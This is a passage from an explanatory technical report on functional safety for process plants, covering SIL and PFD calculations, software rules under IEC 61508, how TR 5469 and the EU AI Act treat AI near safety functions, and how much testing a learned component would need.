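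The result, 0.0088, lies in the SIL 2 band, but to qualify as SIL 2 the function must also meet the standard's minimum level of redundancy for each part. That minimum depends on how complex the device is and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that either trip the function or are detected by the device's own diagnostics. A complex device with a fraction of 75 percent may work alone in a SIL 1 function but needs a backup in a SIL 2 function. Lundteigen describes these limits as "brake pads" on the trust that engineers place in PFD calculations, since an optimistic failure rate would otherwise justify too simple a design.

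The failure rates may understate how often equipment fails in service. Manufacturers leave out systematic faults because they cannot know how customers will install and maintain the equipment, and Lundteigen expects these faults to be the most influential contributor once a device is in service. The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that repair leaves the equipment as good as new. The first assumption fails if a test checks whether the valve moves but not whether it seals.

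### Two valves, and what they have in common

The valve accounts for 70 percent of the calculated PFD, so the designers might put a second, identical valve in the feed line. Either valve can now stop the flow, an arrangement known as one-out-of-two. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both are in a failed state at time $t$ is about $(\lambda t)^2$, and the average becomes:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{(\lambda\tau)^2}{3}$$

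Squaring the single valve's average would give a factor of a quarter instead of a third. That would be too optimistic, because the probability of having failed peaks at the same time for both valves, just before the annual test. With 1.4 failures per million hours, the formula gives about 0.00005, compared with 0.0061 for one valve, so the second valve seems to reduce the risk about 120 times.

Real valves bought to the same specification, fitted to the same pipe and maintained by the same people often fail together. Engineers estimate the share of failures that affect both, which they call beta, and which typically lies between 1 and 10 percent. They treat that share as if it belonged to a single device:

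$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

At a beta of 10 percent, the PFDavg of the pair is about 0.00065, nearly all of it from the second term. The improvement falls from 120 times to about nine times. A third valve would hardly help, since the model assumes that a common cause disables all of them. Lundteigen works through a larger function with three transmitters, a controller and two valves. Including common causes raises its PFD from 0.00075 to 0.0022, which lowers it from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

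When redundant devices fail together, the cause is often mundane. A wrong calibration procedure can make two transmitters read low, and water can freeze inside two actuators (the devices that drive valves) with the same poor design. Using a different type of device in the second position removes some of these shared causes, and pairing an electronic trip with a mechanical relief valve removes more. The redundancy formula does not count a second controller as protection against errors in a program that both controllers share.

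### Checking the work and testing the plant

The standards distinguish verification from validation. Verification compares the output of each step with its input, for example by checking the specification against the LOPA or the program against the specification. Validation checks whether the finished function does what the plant needs. Before start-up, engineers might apply a test pressure to the transmitter, time how long the feed valve takes to close, and confirm that it stays closed until someone presses the reset.

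People from outside the project also carry out a functional safety assessment, which IEC 61511 divides into five possible stages. According to Lundteigen, the first two take place during design and are optional, though often recommended because design errors are expensive to correct later. The third, before start-up, is mandatory. The fourth recurs during operation, perhaps every five years, and the fifth precedes dismantling. One or two assessors typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site, sampling the main documents and questioning staff. They don't have time to repeat the engineering, so they look for missing steps, unsuitable methods and claims without evidence. The assessment therefore depends on the quality of the project's records.

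Once the plant is running, the owner compares the assumed failure rates with the failures that occur. Tests of ten valves like the reactor's should find about one dangerous failure in eight years. If staff find two in the first year, the assumed rate is probably too low, and the owner has to recalculate the PFD. Testing more often lowers the PFD because each failure stays hidden for less time, but the valves still fail as often, so the owner may have to replace them. If the plant is modified, the owner has to return to an earlier phase of the work. Even a new trip limit may require another look at the hazard analysis.

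### Rules for software, which has no failure rate

The controller's rate of 0.1 failures per million hours covers only its electronics, because errors in its program are systematic and have no such rate. According to Bishop's *SILs and Software* (2005), Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced the safety integrity level because engineers thought that systematic failures, especially in software, "could not be treated probabilistically". The level originally indicated how much rigour the development needed. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to it as well.

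In the standard, software has a systematic capability, a rating from 1 to 4 of how well the measures taken against systematic faults suit a given SIL. A SIL 2 function needs both a low enough PFD and software with a systematic capability of at least 2. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* explains that the 2010 edition often uses "SIL" for systematic capability, and that the new edition corrects this. The IEC closed the final vote on one of the new edition's seven parts on 13 November 2026, and Analog Devices expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027.

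For each SIL, IEC 61508 makes some techniques mandatory and grades others as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. Developers may skip a highly recommended technique, but they must justify the omission to the safety assessors, as Graydon describes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*. Certified programming tools are highly recommended at every level, since a faulty compiler could put an error into a correct program. Automated analysis of error-prone parts of the language is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4. Some techniques keep the same grade at every level, but the expected thoroughness rises with the SIL. Documenting each development step, for example, is mandatory throughout.

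Many of the rules limit what programmers may write. The standard advises against unconditional jumps, recursion (a routine that calls itself) and pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), because they make it hard for a reviewer to work out everything a program could do. According to Lundteigen's summary of its safety manual, the industrial supplier ABB lets users write functions up to SIL 3 in a text language on one of its controllers, but without loops. Without loops, it is easy to see that the program will finish in time. The engineering software can refuse to load a program that breaks certain rules.

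Traceability connects each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The requirement "trip the reactor on high pressure" leads to a named transmitter, an input channel, a few lines of logic, an output channel and a named valve. Developers test each piece of code, then the pieces together, then the whole system, each time against the document written at the corresponding stage of design. A reader can trace any requirement to its test, and any line of code back to the requirement it implements.

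These activities are meant to produce software with the 16 properties named in IEC 61508, including correctness, simplicity, predictability, repeatability and freedom from ambiguity. A learned model has difficulty meeting several of these. Analog Devices counts over 200 requirements that contribute to the properties. Developers follow the lifecycle and collect evidence that the software has the properties, rather than building in repeatability as a feature.

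The firms that certify a controller also assess its programming tools and manual. The plant's engineers then write only the small application program that runs on it. IEC 61511 also accepts uncertified equipment if the owner can document satisfactory prior use, which can require a long record. For failure rates taken from field experience, the certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take a thousand devices 3.4 years to accumulate. A software upgrade can invalidate that history because the hours were accumulated on the old version. Hours of software use also count only if the earlier plants used the software in similar ways, and statistical testing has the same difficulty.

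### A shutdown program with 32 cases

The restrictions pay off when engineers come to test. Suppose the reactor's designers replace the single transmitter with three, and trip when any two read high. One faulty transmitter can then neither block a shutdown nor cause a false one. The whole program could be:

```
HighA := PressureA >= 50.0;
HighB := PressureB >= 50.0;
HighC := PressureC >= 50.0;
Vote  := (HighA AND HighB) OR (HighA AND HighC) OR (HighB AND HighC);
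Trip  := Vote OR (Trip AND NOT Reset);
FeedValveOpen := NOT Trip;
```

The controller runs these lines from top to bottom, repeatedly. The fifth line keeps the function tripped until someone presses the reset while the pressure is normal. Each transmitter reads either high or not high, the reset is either pressed or not, and the program stores only whether it had tripped on its previous run. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 cases.

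| Transmitters reading high | Tripped before | Reset pressed | Feed valve | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | Either | Either | Closed | 16 |
| None or one | No | Either | Open | 8 |
| None or one | Yes | No | Closed | 4 |
| None or one | Yes | Yes | Open | 4 |

A tester can run all 32 in an afternoon, plus a few readings just above and below 50 psi on each transmitter. If each reading arrives as one of 65,536 values, three transmitters allow about 280 trillion combinations, and testing them all at two a second would take about 4.5 million years. The short test suffices because the first three lines show that the program uses the pressure only to compare it with 50, whereas the tablet grader described earlier has no such line for a reviewer to read.

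Even so, this program does not meet its specification, which requires an invalid signal to count as a high reading. A transmitter with a broken wire may appear to the controller to read zero pressure, which the program treats as normal. Two broken wires would disable the function without anyone knowing. All 32 tests would still pass, because the tester derived them from the program. An engineer who traces the requirement forward from the specification will find neither code nor test for it. Once the programmer adds it, each transmitter has three possible conditions instead of two, and the number of cases rises to 108.

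Exhaustive testing of this kind does not cover the software inside the controller, which is far larger than the application program and is the reason for certification. It also cannot show whether 50 psi is the right limit.

### Whether a prescribed process is good evidence

None of the software rules measures how often the finished program fails. Bishop argues that there is "no technical basis" for linking the techniques recommended for a SIL to the failure rate it implies, and calls it an abuse of the standard to claim that rate merely because developers used the techniques. For example, good commercial practice can leave about three faults per thousand lines, so the same techniques might leave 3 faults in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program.

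Bishop's own example is a program of 200,000 lines, developed under a process that complied with SIL 1. Its developers found 800 faults, of which 25 were dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained at release. A formula that he had developed with Bloomfield turns this into a failure rate. If software contains $N$ faults and runs for $T$ hours under unchanging conditions, with each fault corrected once it shows itself, the failure rate afterwards is at most

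$$\lambda \leq \frac{N}{eT}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula allowed for a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures in a function that works continuously. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the bound was cautious, but that is far too short a run to demonstrate SIL 1. Other protections made the shortfall tolerable. Bishop calculates that the same process could meet SIL 1 for a program of 10,000 lines, given about 10,000 hours of testing.

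Others question the standards in general. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that aviation software has a good safety record, but little is known about whether its standards work. The effect of a standard can't be separated from that of experienced teams and cautious design, because nobody builds the same aircraft with and without the standard to compare. *Software Safety Arguments* adds that it is often impossible to assess, even in operation, whether software from a prescribed process has reached the required level of safety. It proposes judging the evidence about the product itself, and McDermid also discusses the advantages of this approach.

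In February 2025, Derek Jones asked practitioners on the System Safety Mailing List what evidence there was that following a process leads to reliable code. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, replied with examples. The British firm Praxis (later Altran UK) regularly estimated the reliability its products achieved. It built Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines, for the US National Security Agency, aiming to produce software without errors. Ladkin recalled only two bugs being found later. Ladkin added that civil aircraft are full of highly reliable software that manufacturers developed under aviation standards.

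The rest of the thread was about project size. Robert Schaefer, who had spent 26 years in the defence industry, replied that processes suited to small projects do not scale to large ones, where contradictions between requirements go unnoticed and early phases use up the money meant for testing. He gave no failure data. Nor did a developer who signed as steve (2025), who disagreed, having used one process both for programs under 5,000 lines and for the mission systems of the P-8 Poseidon patrol aircraft, which have about 7 million lines.

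Ladkin's reply is a good answer to the claim that disciplined development achieves nothing, but a weaker answer to Bishop. Ladkin stressed methods that establish objective properties of the code, with suitable languages and tools. These methods yield evidence about a particular program, which is what the critics want. The standards also call for some of this evidence, since tests and code analysis examine the product. It remains doubtful whether using the techniques listed for SIL 2 shows that the software will fail less than once in 100 demands.

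That step hardly matters for the reactor's shutdown program, because engineers can check every case. It matters more for the large amount of software inside the controller, and most for software that nobody can specify completely, where the safety argument would have to rely more on the quality of the development process. Bishop proposed addressing such gaps by giving the software level its own name, distinct from the SIL of the safety function, and defining it by the number of dangerous faults likely to remain. The IEC's new edition distinguishes more clearly between required SIL and achieved systematic capability. Under Bishop's definition, developers would also have to show what their process achieves, because listing the techniques they used would no longer be enough.

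## What the functional-safety standards and the EU AI Act say about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 deals with AI in one row of a table in part 3, IEC 61508-3. The table rates techniques for designing the architecture of safety software. The row is for "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which the standard neither recommends nor advises against at SIL 1 and rates "NR" (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The table matters to process plants because IEC 61511 refers anyone who writes a safety function in a general-purpose programming language to IEC 61508-3.

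The row covers only software that reacts to faults in a system and limits their effects. The standard's short description of the technique mentions rules derived from the specification, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s better than a neural network. A model that has learned from plant data when to close a reactor's feed valve does not correct faults, so strictly speaking the row does not cover it, but nothing else in the 2010 edition comes closer to a ruling on such a model.

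Developers may still use a measure rated "not recommended", but according to Lundteigen they should justify it. For software, they explain their reasons during safety planning, refer to the properties the finished software must have, and agree the justification with the assessor.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, repeats the standard's informal scale of rigour for evidence. Black-box tests based on judgement, or field trials, are the minimum at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 3, developers should aim for objective acceptance criteria, such as tests with measured coverage. The top grade is systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. Developers can run black-box tests on a learned model as easily as on any other program, but coverage is much harder to measure because it relates the tests to the program's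 requirements or structure, and a learned model has neither in a form that a reviewer can read. Justifying the use of a learned model is therefore conceivable at SIL 2 and very difficult above it.

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition more strictly, as not permitting AI at all, because a trained model can hardly achieve four of the properties that the standard lists: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour.

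The four gaps explain why an assessor would rarely accept the justification, even though the standard's wording is not a prohibition. None of the gaps depends on the output varying between runs, and the frozen tablet grader has all four.

### Usage levels: where the AI sits

ISO and IEC published more detailed guidance in January 2024, in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. India has adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

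TR 5469 sorts each use of AI by its influence on safety, which determines the usage level, and by how well engineers can show that the technology is sound. The table applies the six usage levels to the reactor from the previous section.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically | A learned model closes the feed valve when it predicts a runaway |
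| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make decisions | A model in the safety controller warns that the feed valve is starting to stick |
| B1 | Only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | An LLM writes shutdown logic that engineers load into the controller |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automated decisions | An LLM suggests test cases for the shutdown logic |
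| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser runs the reactor closer to its limit, so the safety function has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour | A model forecasts steam costs on a computer that cannot send anything to the control system |

The boundary between levels C and D matters most for plants because many of the new tools advise operators or adjust the process without being part of the safety system. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes the demand rate, meaning how often the safety system has to act. Level C also includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure would not be critical to reaching an acceptable risk. For level D, TR 5469 gives the example of AI in a "sandbox", a closed software environment that it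 cannot reach outside.

### Technology classes: what engineers can show

In Class I, developers can build and review the technology under the existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of what is necessary, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. In Class III, developers cannot identify methods to cover what the standards leave out.

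A single product may contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can belong to Class I, because they are ordinary software that developers can review line by line. The trained network more likely belongs to Class II or III. A model learned from data can still belong to Class I. If engineers fit a simple formula to plant data, analyse its parameters and check them against established engineering knowledge, they can treat it like any other formula. They cannot do this when the parameters are too many and too entangled for anyone to check.

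The two classifications combine as follows.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing risk-reduction methods apply | Existing methods, plus further requirements that suit the application | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing methods apply | Existing methods apply | Existing methods apply |

TR 5469 also excludes adaptive models from levels A1 to C, where training must finish before the model goes into use. A model may continue to learn only at level D.

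The scheme is coarse. It uses the same wording for a Class II model that can trip a reactor (A1) and a Class II model that proposes test cases (B2), so the developer must work out how much more the first one needs. It does not link usage levels to SILs or sort models by whether they give the same output for the same input. According to TR 5469, many AI systems are deterministic once trained, and their output only seems probabilistic because their surroundings are so complex. This fits the tablet grader but is a poor description of a hosted LLM.

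### What Class II requires

Most learned models that a plant might realistically want near a safety function would have to qualify as Class II, so the usefulness of TR 5469 depends on how developers find the "further requirements". Its method divides an AI system into three stages, which are acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers name the properties they want, choose methods that promote them, and set criteria for accepting the result. They then make an overall argument connecting the criteria to the level of risk the company tolerates.

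Suppose an engineering firm wants a learned model to predict runaways in the reactor. For the data, it might require a minimum number of examples of each cooling failure in the HAZOP. For the training, it might require that slightly noisy sensor readings leave the prediction unchanged, and test this with artificial noise. For the outputs, it might require a monitor that catches a set share of readings unlike the training data. Another firm could choose different properties and thresholds for the same reactor, and TR 5469 gives an assessor no fixed criterion for deciding between them.

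Verification is also harder than for conventional software, where each safeguard normally has its own piece of logic that engineers can test separately. Training examples added to deal with one hazard may change how a learned model responds to another, just as retraining can upset the tablet grader. Because of this, TR 5469 puts more weight on the architecture around a model than on improving the model itself, and it describes three arrangements:

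- A detector watches the model's inputs, outputs or internal state, and switches to a conventional controller or a safe shutdown when something looks wrong.
- A supervisor holds the model's output within limits that engineers have shown to be safe.
- Several models work in parallel and vote. Separate teams should build them from different data.

All three have weaknesses. A detector can miss errors because learned classifiers are often confident when they are wrong. If the supervisor's limits are tight, the model just imitates the limiter and the plant gains nothing from using the model. Loose limits can fail in a process that responds slowly. In the reactor, for example, a fixed cap on the feed rate would not help if unreacted material had already accumulated, so the limit would have to depend on the reactor's state as well as the model's latest command.

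### A hydrogen forecast that claims level D

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, applied this scheme to their own operator aid for fueling ships with compressed hydrogen, a process called bunkering. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4 to 75 percent, and a leak in the small room where the pipe joins the ship's tank could quickly raise the concentration to 4 percent. At that point an emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically. Sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed simulation of the gas takes hours. The aid forecasts the concentration within seconds, so that operators can slow the bunkering or start the ventilation before the shutdown becomes necessary.

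To make the forecast, seven small neural networks first use ten seconds of readings from 29 sensors, taken at the start of the leak, to estimate its size, and the system averages their estimates. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range as well as a best estimate for each prediction, then predicts the concentration at any point in the room. The range widens where there is little data.

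The data came from 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released into a channel 5.8 metres long. The trimmed set contains about 182,000 readings, but they come from only 32 leaks, and readings from the same leak are closely related. Flehmig and colleagues therefore kept all the readings from each test together when they divided the data, and did the final check on four tests they had not used to develop the Gaussian process.

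| Measure on the test data | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated leak rate | 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of 0.04 to 1.27 |
| Average error in concentration, given the true leak rate | 1.8 percentage points |
| Average error in concentration, given the estimated leak rate | 2.5 percentage points |
| Measurements inside the 95 percent range | 99.0 percent |
| Average width of the 95 percent range | 12.8 percentage points |

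Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.8 points with the sensors' accuracy of 1 point and conclude that the model comes close to the limit of what the equipment can measure. For an operator, the more relevant comparison is with the 4 percent at which hydrogen becomes flammable. In service nobody knows the true leak rate, so the expected error is 2.5 points, more than half of that threshold. The model's ranges contain the measured value at least as often as intended, which is the right side to err on, and Flehmig and colleagues rejected another version whose narrower ranges often missed it. But the chosen model's ranges average 12.8 points in width, so they will often include both harmless and flammable concentrations.

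Few of the tests had large leaks, and the networks also severely underestimated leak rates above 1 gram per second, so the Gaussian process predicted too little hydrogen. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the system would understate the hazard when the leak is most severe, and they rely on the shutdown to contain the consequences.

### The architecture, and whether it is really level D

In the design, conventional logic without AI carries out the shutdown and must meet the necessary SIL on its own. The AI aid receives copies of the shutdown's sensor readings. Hand-written rules, called the "input guard", reject missing or frozen signals, and a monitor flags readings unlike the training data and unusual behaviour inside the models. The aid then displays its recommendation, and the operator decides whether to act on it. The input guard and the monitor still need concrete implementation,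 so most of the protection around the forecast has been designed but not built.

Flehmig and colleagues put the aid at level D because it is advisory and cannot interfere with the shutdown. Existing methods suffice for any technology class at level D, so the team doesn't have to determine the aid's class. Level D would also let them update the model while it is in use.

The physical separation supports the claim, but the purpose of the aid does not. The aid is meant to help operators prevent shutdowns, so it should reduce the demand rate on the safety system, and TR 5469 gives a change in that rate as its example of level C. A lower demand rate does no harm if the designers size the shutdown as though the aid did not exist, but a higher one would. Suppose leaks reach the flammable limit once in ten years because operators step in at the first abnormal reading. If operators learn to wait for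 the forecast, and it underestimates large leaks, leaks might reach the limit once in five years. The shutdown would be no more likely to fail on each demand, but accidents would be twice as frequent.

At level C the developers would have to show that the aid belongs to Class I, or identify the further requirements of Class II, and they could not let it learn in service. These conditions are reasonable for a tool that influences what operators do during a leak. Because the forecast and the shutdown share sensors, a sensor that drifts low would give both a false reading. A LOPA should therefore not credit the operator's response to the forecast as an independent layer of protection.

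The study shows that a team can apply the scheme to a real design, and that the result depends on how the team interprets a short definition. A technical report doesn't require an assessor to approve the classification, so little stops developers from choosing the level with the lightest obligations.

### What is still in draft

The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements but ranks below a full international standard. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October. Developers can prepare for it but cannot yet claim compliance with a published version.

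The draft's scope largely follows that of TR 5469. According to the British standards body BSI, it covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps to design, develop and verify safety functions. Verification is new, as TR 5469 mentions only design and development. An AI tool that checks safety logic can miss an error, just as one that writes the logic can introduce one. The draft also adds general considerations on how security threats could affect the safety of an AI system.

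The third edition of IEC 61508 has reached its final votes. TR 5469 reported in 2024 that the rows on AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration were under review for a future edition. It connects dynamic reconfiguration with models that adjust their own weights in use. Until the new edition is out, the 2010 ratings apply, and the team on a project begun under them will need to agree with its assessor which edition governs the rest of the work.

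### When the EU AI Act applies to a plant

The functional-safety standards describe how to make a safety function dependable, while the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law about who must do what before an AI system goes on the market or into use. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, whether or not it gives the same output each time. Its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The reactor's 32-case shutdown program is therefore not an AI system, but the tablet grader is.

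The strictest duties for permitted systems fall on "high-risk" ones, and a plant's AI can become high-risk in two ways.

The first is through critical infrastructure. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that serve as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Gas networks, district heating and power stations, including nuclear ones, can all fall under it. Refineries, chemical works and drug factories are not on the list. The criterion is whether a failure could endanger many people and disrupt a service on which society depends, regardless of how much dangerous material is on a site. A district heating plant may therefore come under Annex III when a chlorine works that has to submit a full safety report under Seveso III does not.

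The second is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2024 list includes the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, and chemical plants commonly use both kinds of equipment. Under the pressure equipment directive, devices that shut a vessel down to keep it within its limits normally fall into the highest category, which requires assessment by an outside body. If a manufacturer sold a device that used machine learning to close the feed valve at high pressure, the AI system would probably meet both conditions. The answer is less clear when an owner assembles a safety function on site from separately certified parts, because it may be hard to say which product the AI belongs to.

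Both routes depend on the term "safety component". The 2024 text defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, the preamble describes the term more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A model that shuts down a turbine on abnormal vibration fits that description, while one that tunes the burners for efficiency generally does not. An assistant that advises control room staff during an emergency is a borderline case. Its provider may also claim the exemption for Annex III systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but must document that assessment.

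The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Annex III systems, such as those in power stations, now have until 2 December 2027, and safety components of products under Annex I have until 2 August 2028. A system in use before its date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A plant that uses a learned model should settle whether retraining counts as such a change before the model's first update.

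Once the duties apply, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and allow for effective human oversight. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. The company that uses the system in its plant must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs for at least six months. A company that develops a model for its own plant takes on both sets of duties.

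None of these duties requires identical outputs for identical inputs, or a complete specification. A provider could honestly document a model's error rate, satisfy the Act, and still lack the evidence to persuade an IEC 61508 assessor to allow the model into a SIL 2 function. Conversely, a simple learned formula could pass as Class I under TR 5469 and still count as a high-risk AI system because it protects a gas network. A plant in the EU that puts AI near a safety function therefore has to make both assessments separately.

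## How much testing a learned component would need

Testers can present a neural network with many emergencies and count its mistakes, even though nobody can check its weights line by line. This looks promising because each safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to a band of failure probabilities, and testers can estimate a failure probability from that count.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a learned model decides when to close the reactor's feed valve, and fails in a fraction $p$ of emergencies. It handles one emergency correctly with probability $1-p$, and $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A model that fails one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of passing 10 tests, but less than a 5 percent chance of passing 29. If a model does pass 29, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than one time in ten. For a confidence level $C$, the tester sets $(1-p)^n$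 equal to $1-C$ and solves for the number of tests, rounding up:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| SIL | Upper limit of the band | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence | Tests with one failure allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

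*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same counts in round numbers, about $3/p$ at 95 percent confidence. A model that passes this many tests has only just entered the band. An advisory annex to IEC 61508 has its own table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). That table uses the lower limit of each band, so it requires ten times as many demands, from 300 for SIL 1 to 300,000 for SIL 4.

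The reactor's safety function must have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of no more than 0.02, and its transmitter, controller and valve account for 0.0088 of that. This leaves about 0.011 for the model's mistakes. Showing that the model stays within that limit takes 266 tests, far more than the 29 needed for SIL 1.

### When the model fails a test

One failure raises the number of tests required by more than half, as the last column shows. The tester also has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If the plan is 299 tests without failure, but the tester responds to a single failure by continuing to 473 tests, a model exactly at the SIL 2 limit will pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

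Developers will more likely want to retrain the model and restart testing from zero. Each restart gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. If 14 successive versions are all at the SIL 2 limit, the chance that at least one passes 299 tests is slightly more than 50%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. The assessor keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. In their example, testing must show a 99 percent probability that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. This takes 4,602 test demands with no failures, or 9,229 with one.

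### Emergencies that nobody has recorded

The formula treats each test as a random draw from the emergencies the model will meet in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in testing must be identical to the mix in service. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs at a new site, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

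Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough test cases. The example reactor loses cooling about once in ten years, so 299 real cases would take about 3,000 years. Testers therefore have to construct cases, and they can only construct the ones they have thought of. A model tested on the scenarios in Louisville's 2008 hazard study could have passed every test without being tested on the reaction that destroyed the plant.

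Large data sets can also contain few independent trials, because all the readings from one runaway come from a single emergency. Flehmig and colleagues, for example, used only four leaks in the final check of their hydrogen forecast. Getting all four right would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that a model fails less than 53 percent of the time.

Assessors can allow for some dependence between tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this dependence in the calculation, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to build doubts about independence into the final claim. Even small departures from independence can change the result considerably, according to Salako and Muhammad.

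### A component that stays the same

The failure probability also has to remain constant during the test and afterwards. Daniels and Tudor argue that this is rarely true of software. A program with a 16-bit counter may run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles leap years could have started on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and failed on 29 February 2020.

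Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the conditions of the statistical model, so they don't show that the model is wrong. That is mathematically correct, but a tester who doesn't know about the counter can't tell that the condition has failed. A frozen network that looks only at current readings is less prone to this problem than much conventional software, because it keeps no memory between demands.

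Ladkin and Littlewood restrict their method to deterministic programs, but the arithmetic can still hold for software whose output varies randomly. If a large language model (LLM) has a fixed chance of answering wrongly, the test measures its average error rate over both its random draws and the emergencies. The test conditions must then match those in service in every respect that affects the draws, including server load.

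An update is a more serious problem, since the earlier tests were of a different model. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data, and they limit the claim to the hardware used in the test. A plant that retrained a SIL 2 model every month would need at least 299 new tests a month. Rerunning the old tests would be easy, but once developers have retrained the model in response to the results, those tests no longer show how it handles unfamiliar emergencies. A model that keeps learning in service changes before the tests can be finished.

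### Knowing the right answer

Testers must notice every failure, which is easy when the rule is to trip at 50 psi. For a model that predicts runaways, testers have to know whether a runaway would have followed, and plant records may not show this. If the model closes the valve and nothing happens, it may have prevented an accident or tripped for no reason. If it leaves the valve open and an operator happens to reduce the feed, the records may look normal even if the model missed a developing runaway.

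A simulator solves this problem because its users can let the runaway happen. It can also produce thousands of emergencies quickly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that sufficient testing of a complete system may be feasible where developers have a realistic simulation and high confidence in it.

That confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend treating a doubtful assumption cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. For the reactor, this means that if one real runaway in 200 develops in a way the simulator does not reproduce, nobody can claim a PFD below 0.005 for the model, even after a million simulated successes. Showing by counting alone that the simulator is right in 99.9 percent of real runaways would take 2,995 real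 runaways, so engineers would have to rely on laboratory tests of the chemistry instead.

### The case against testing for very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the highest levels of software reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

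They also examine repairing faults as they appear. In one experimental program, removing six bugs reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend held, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

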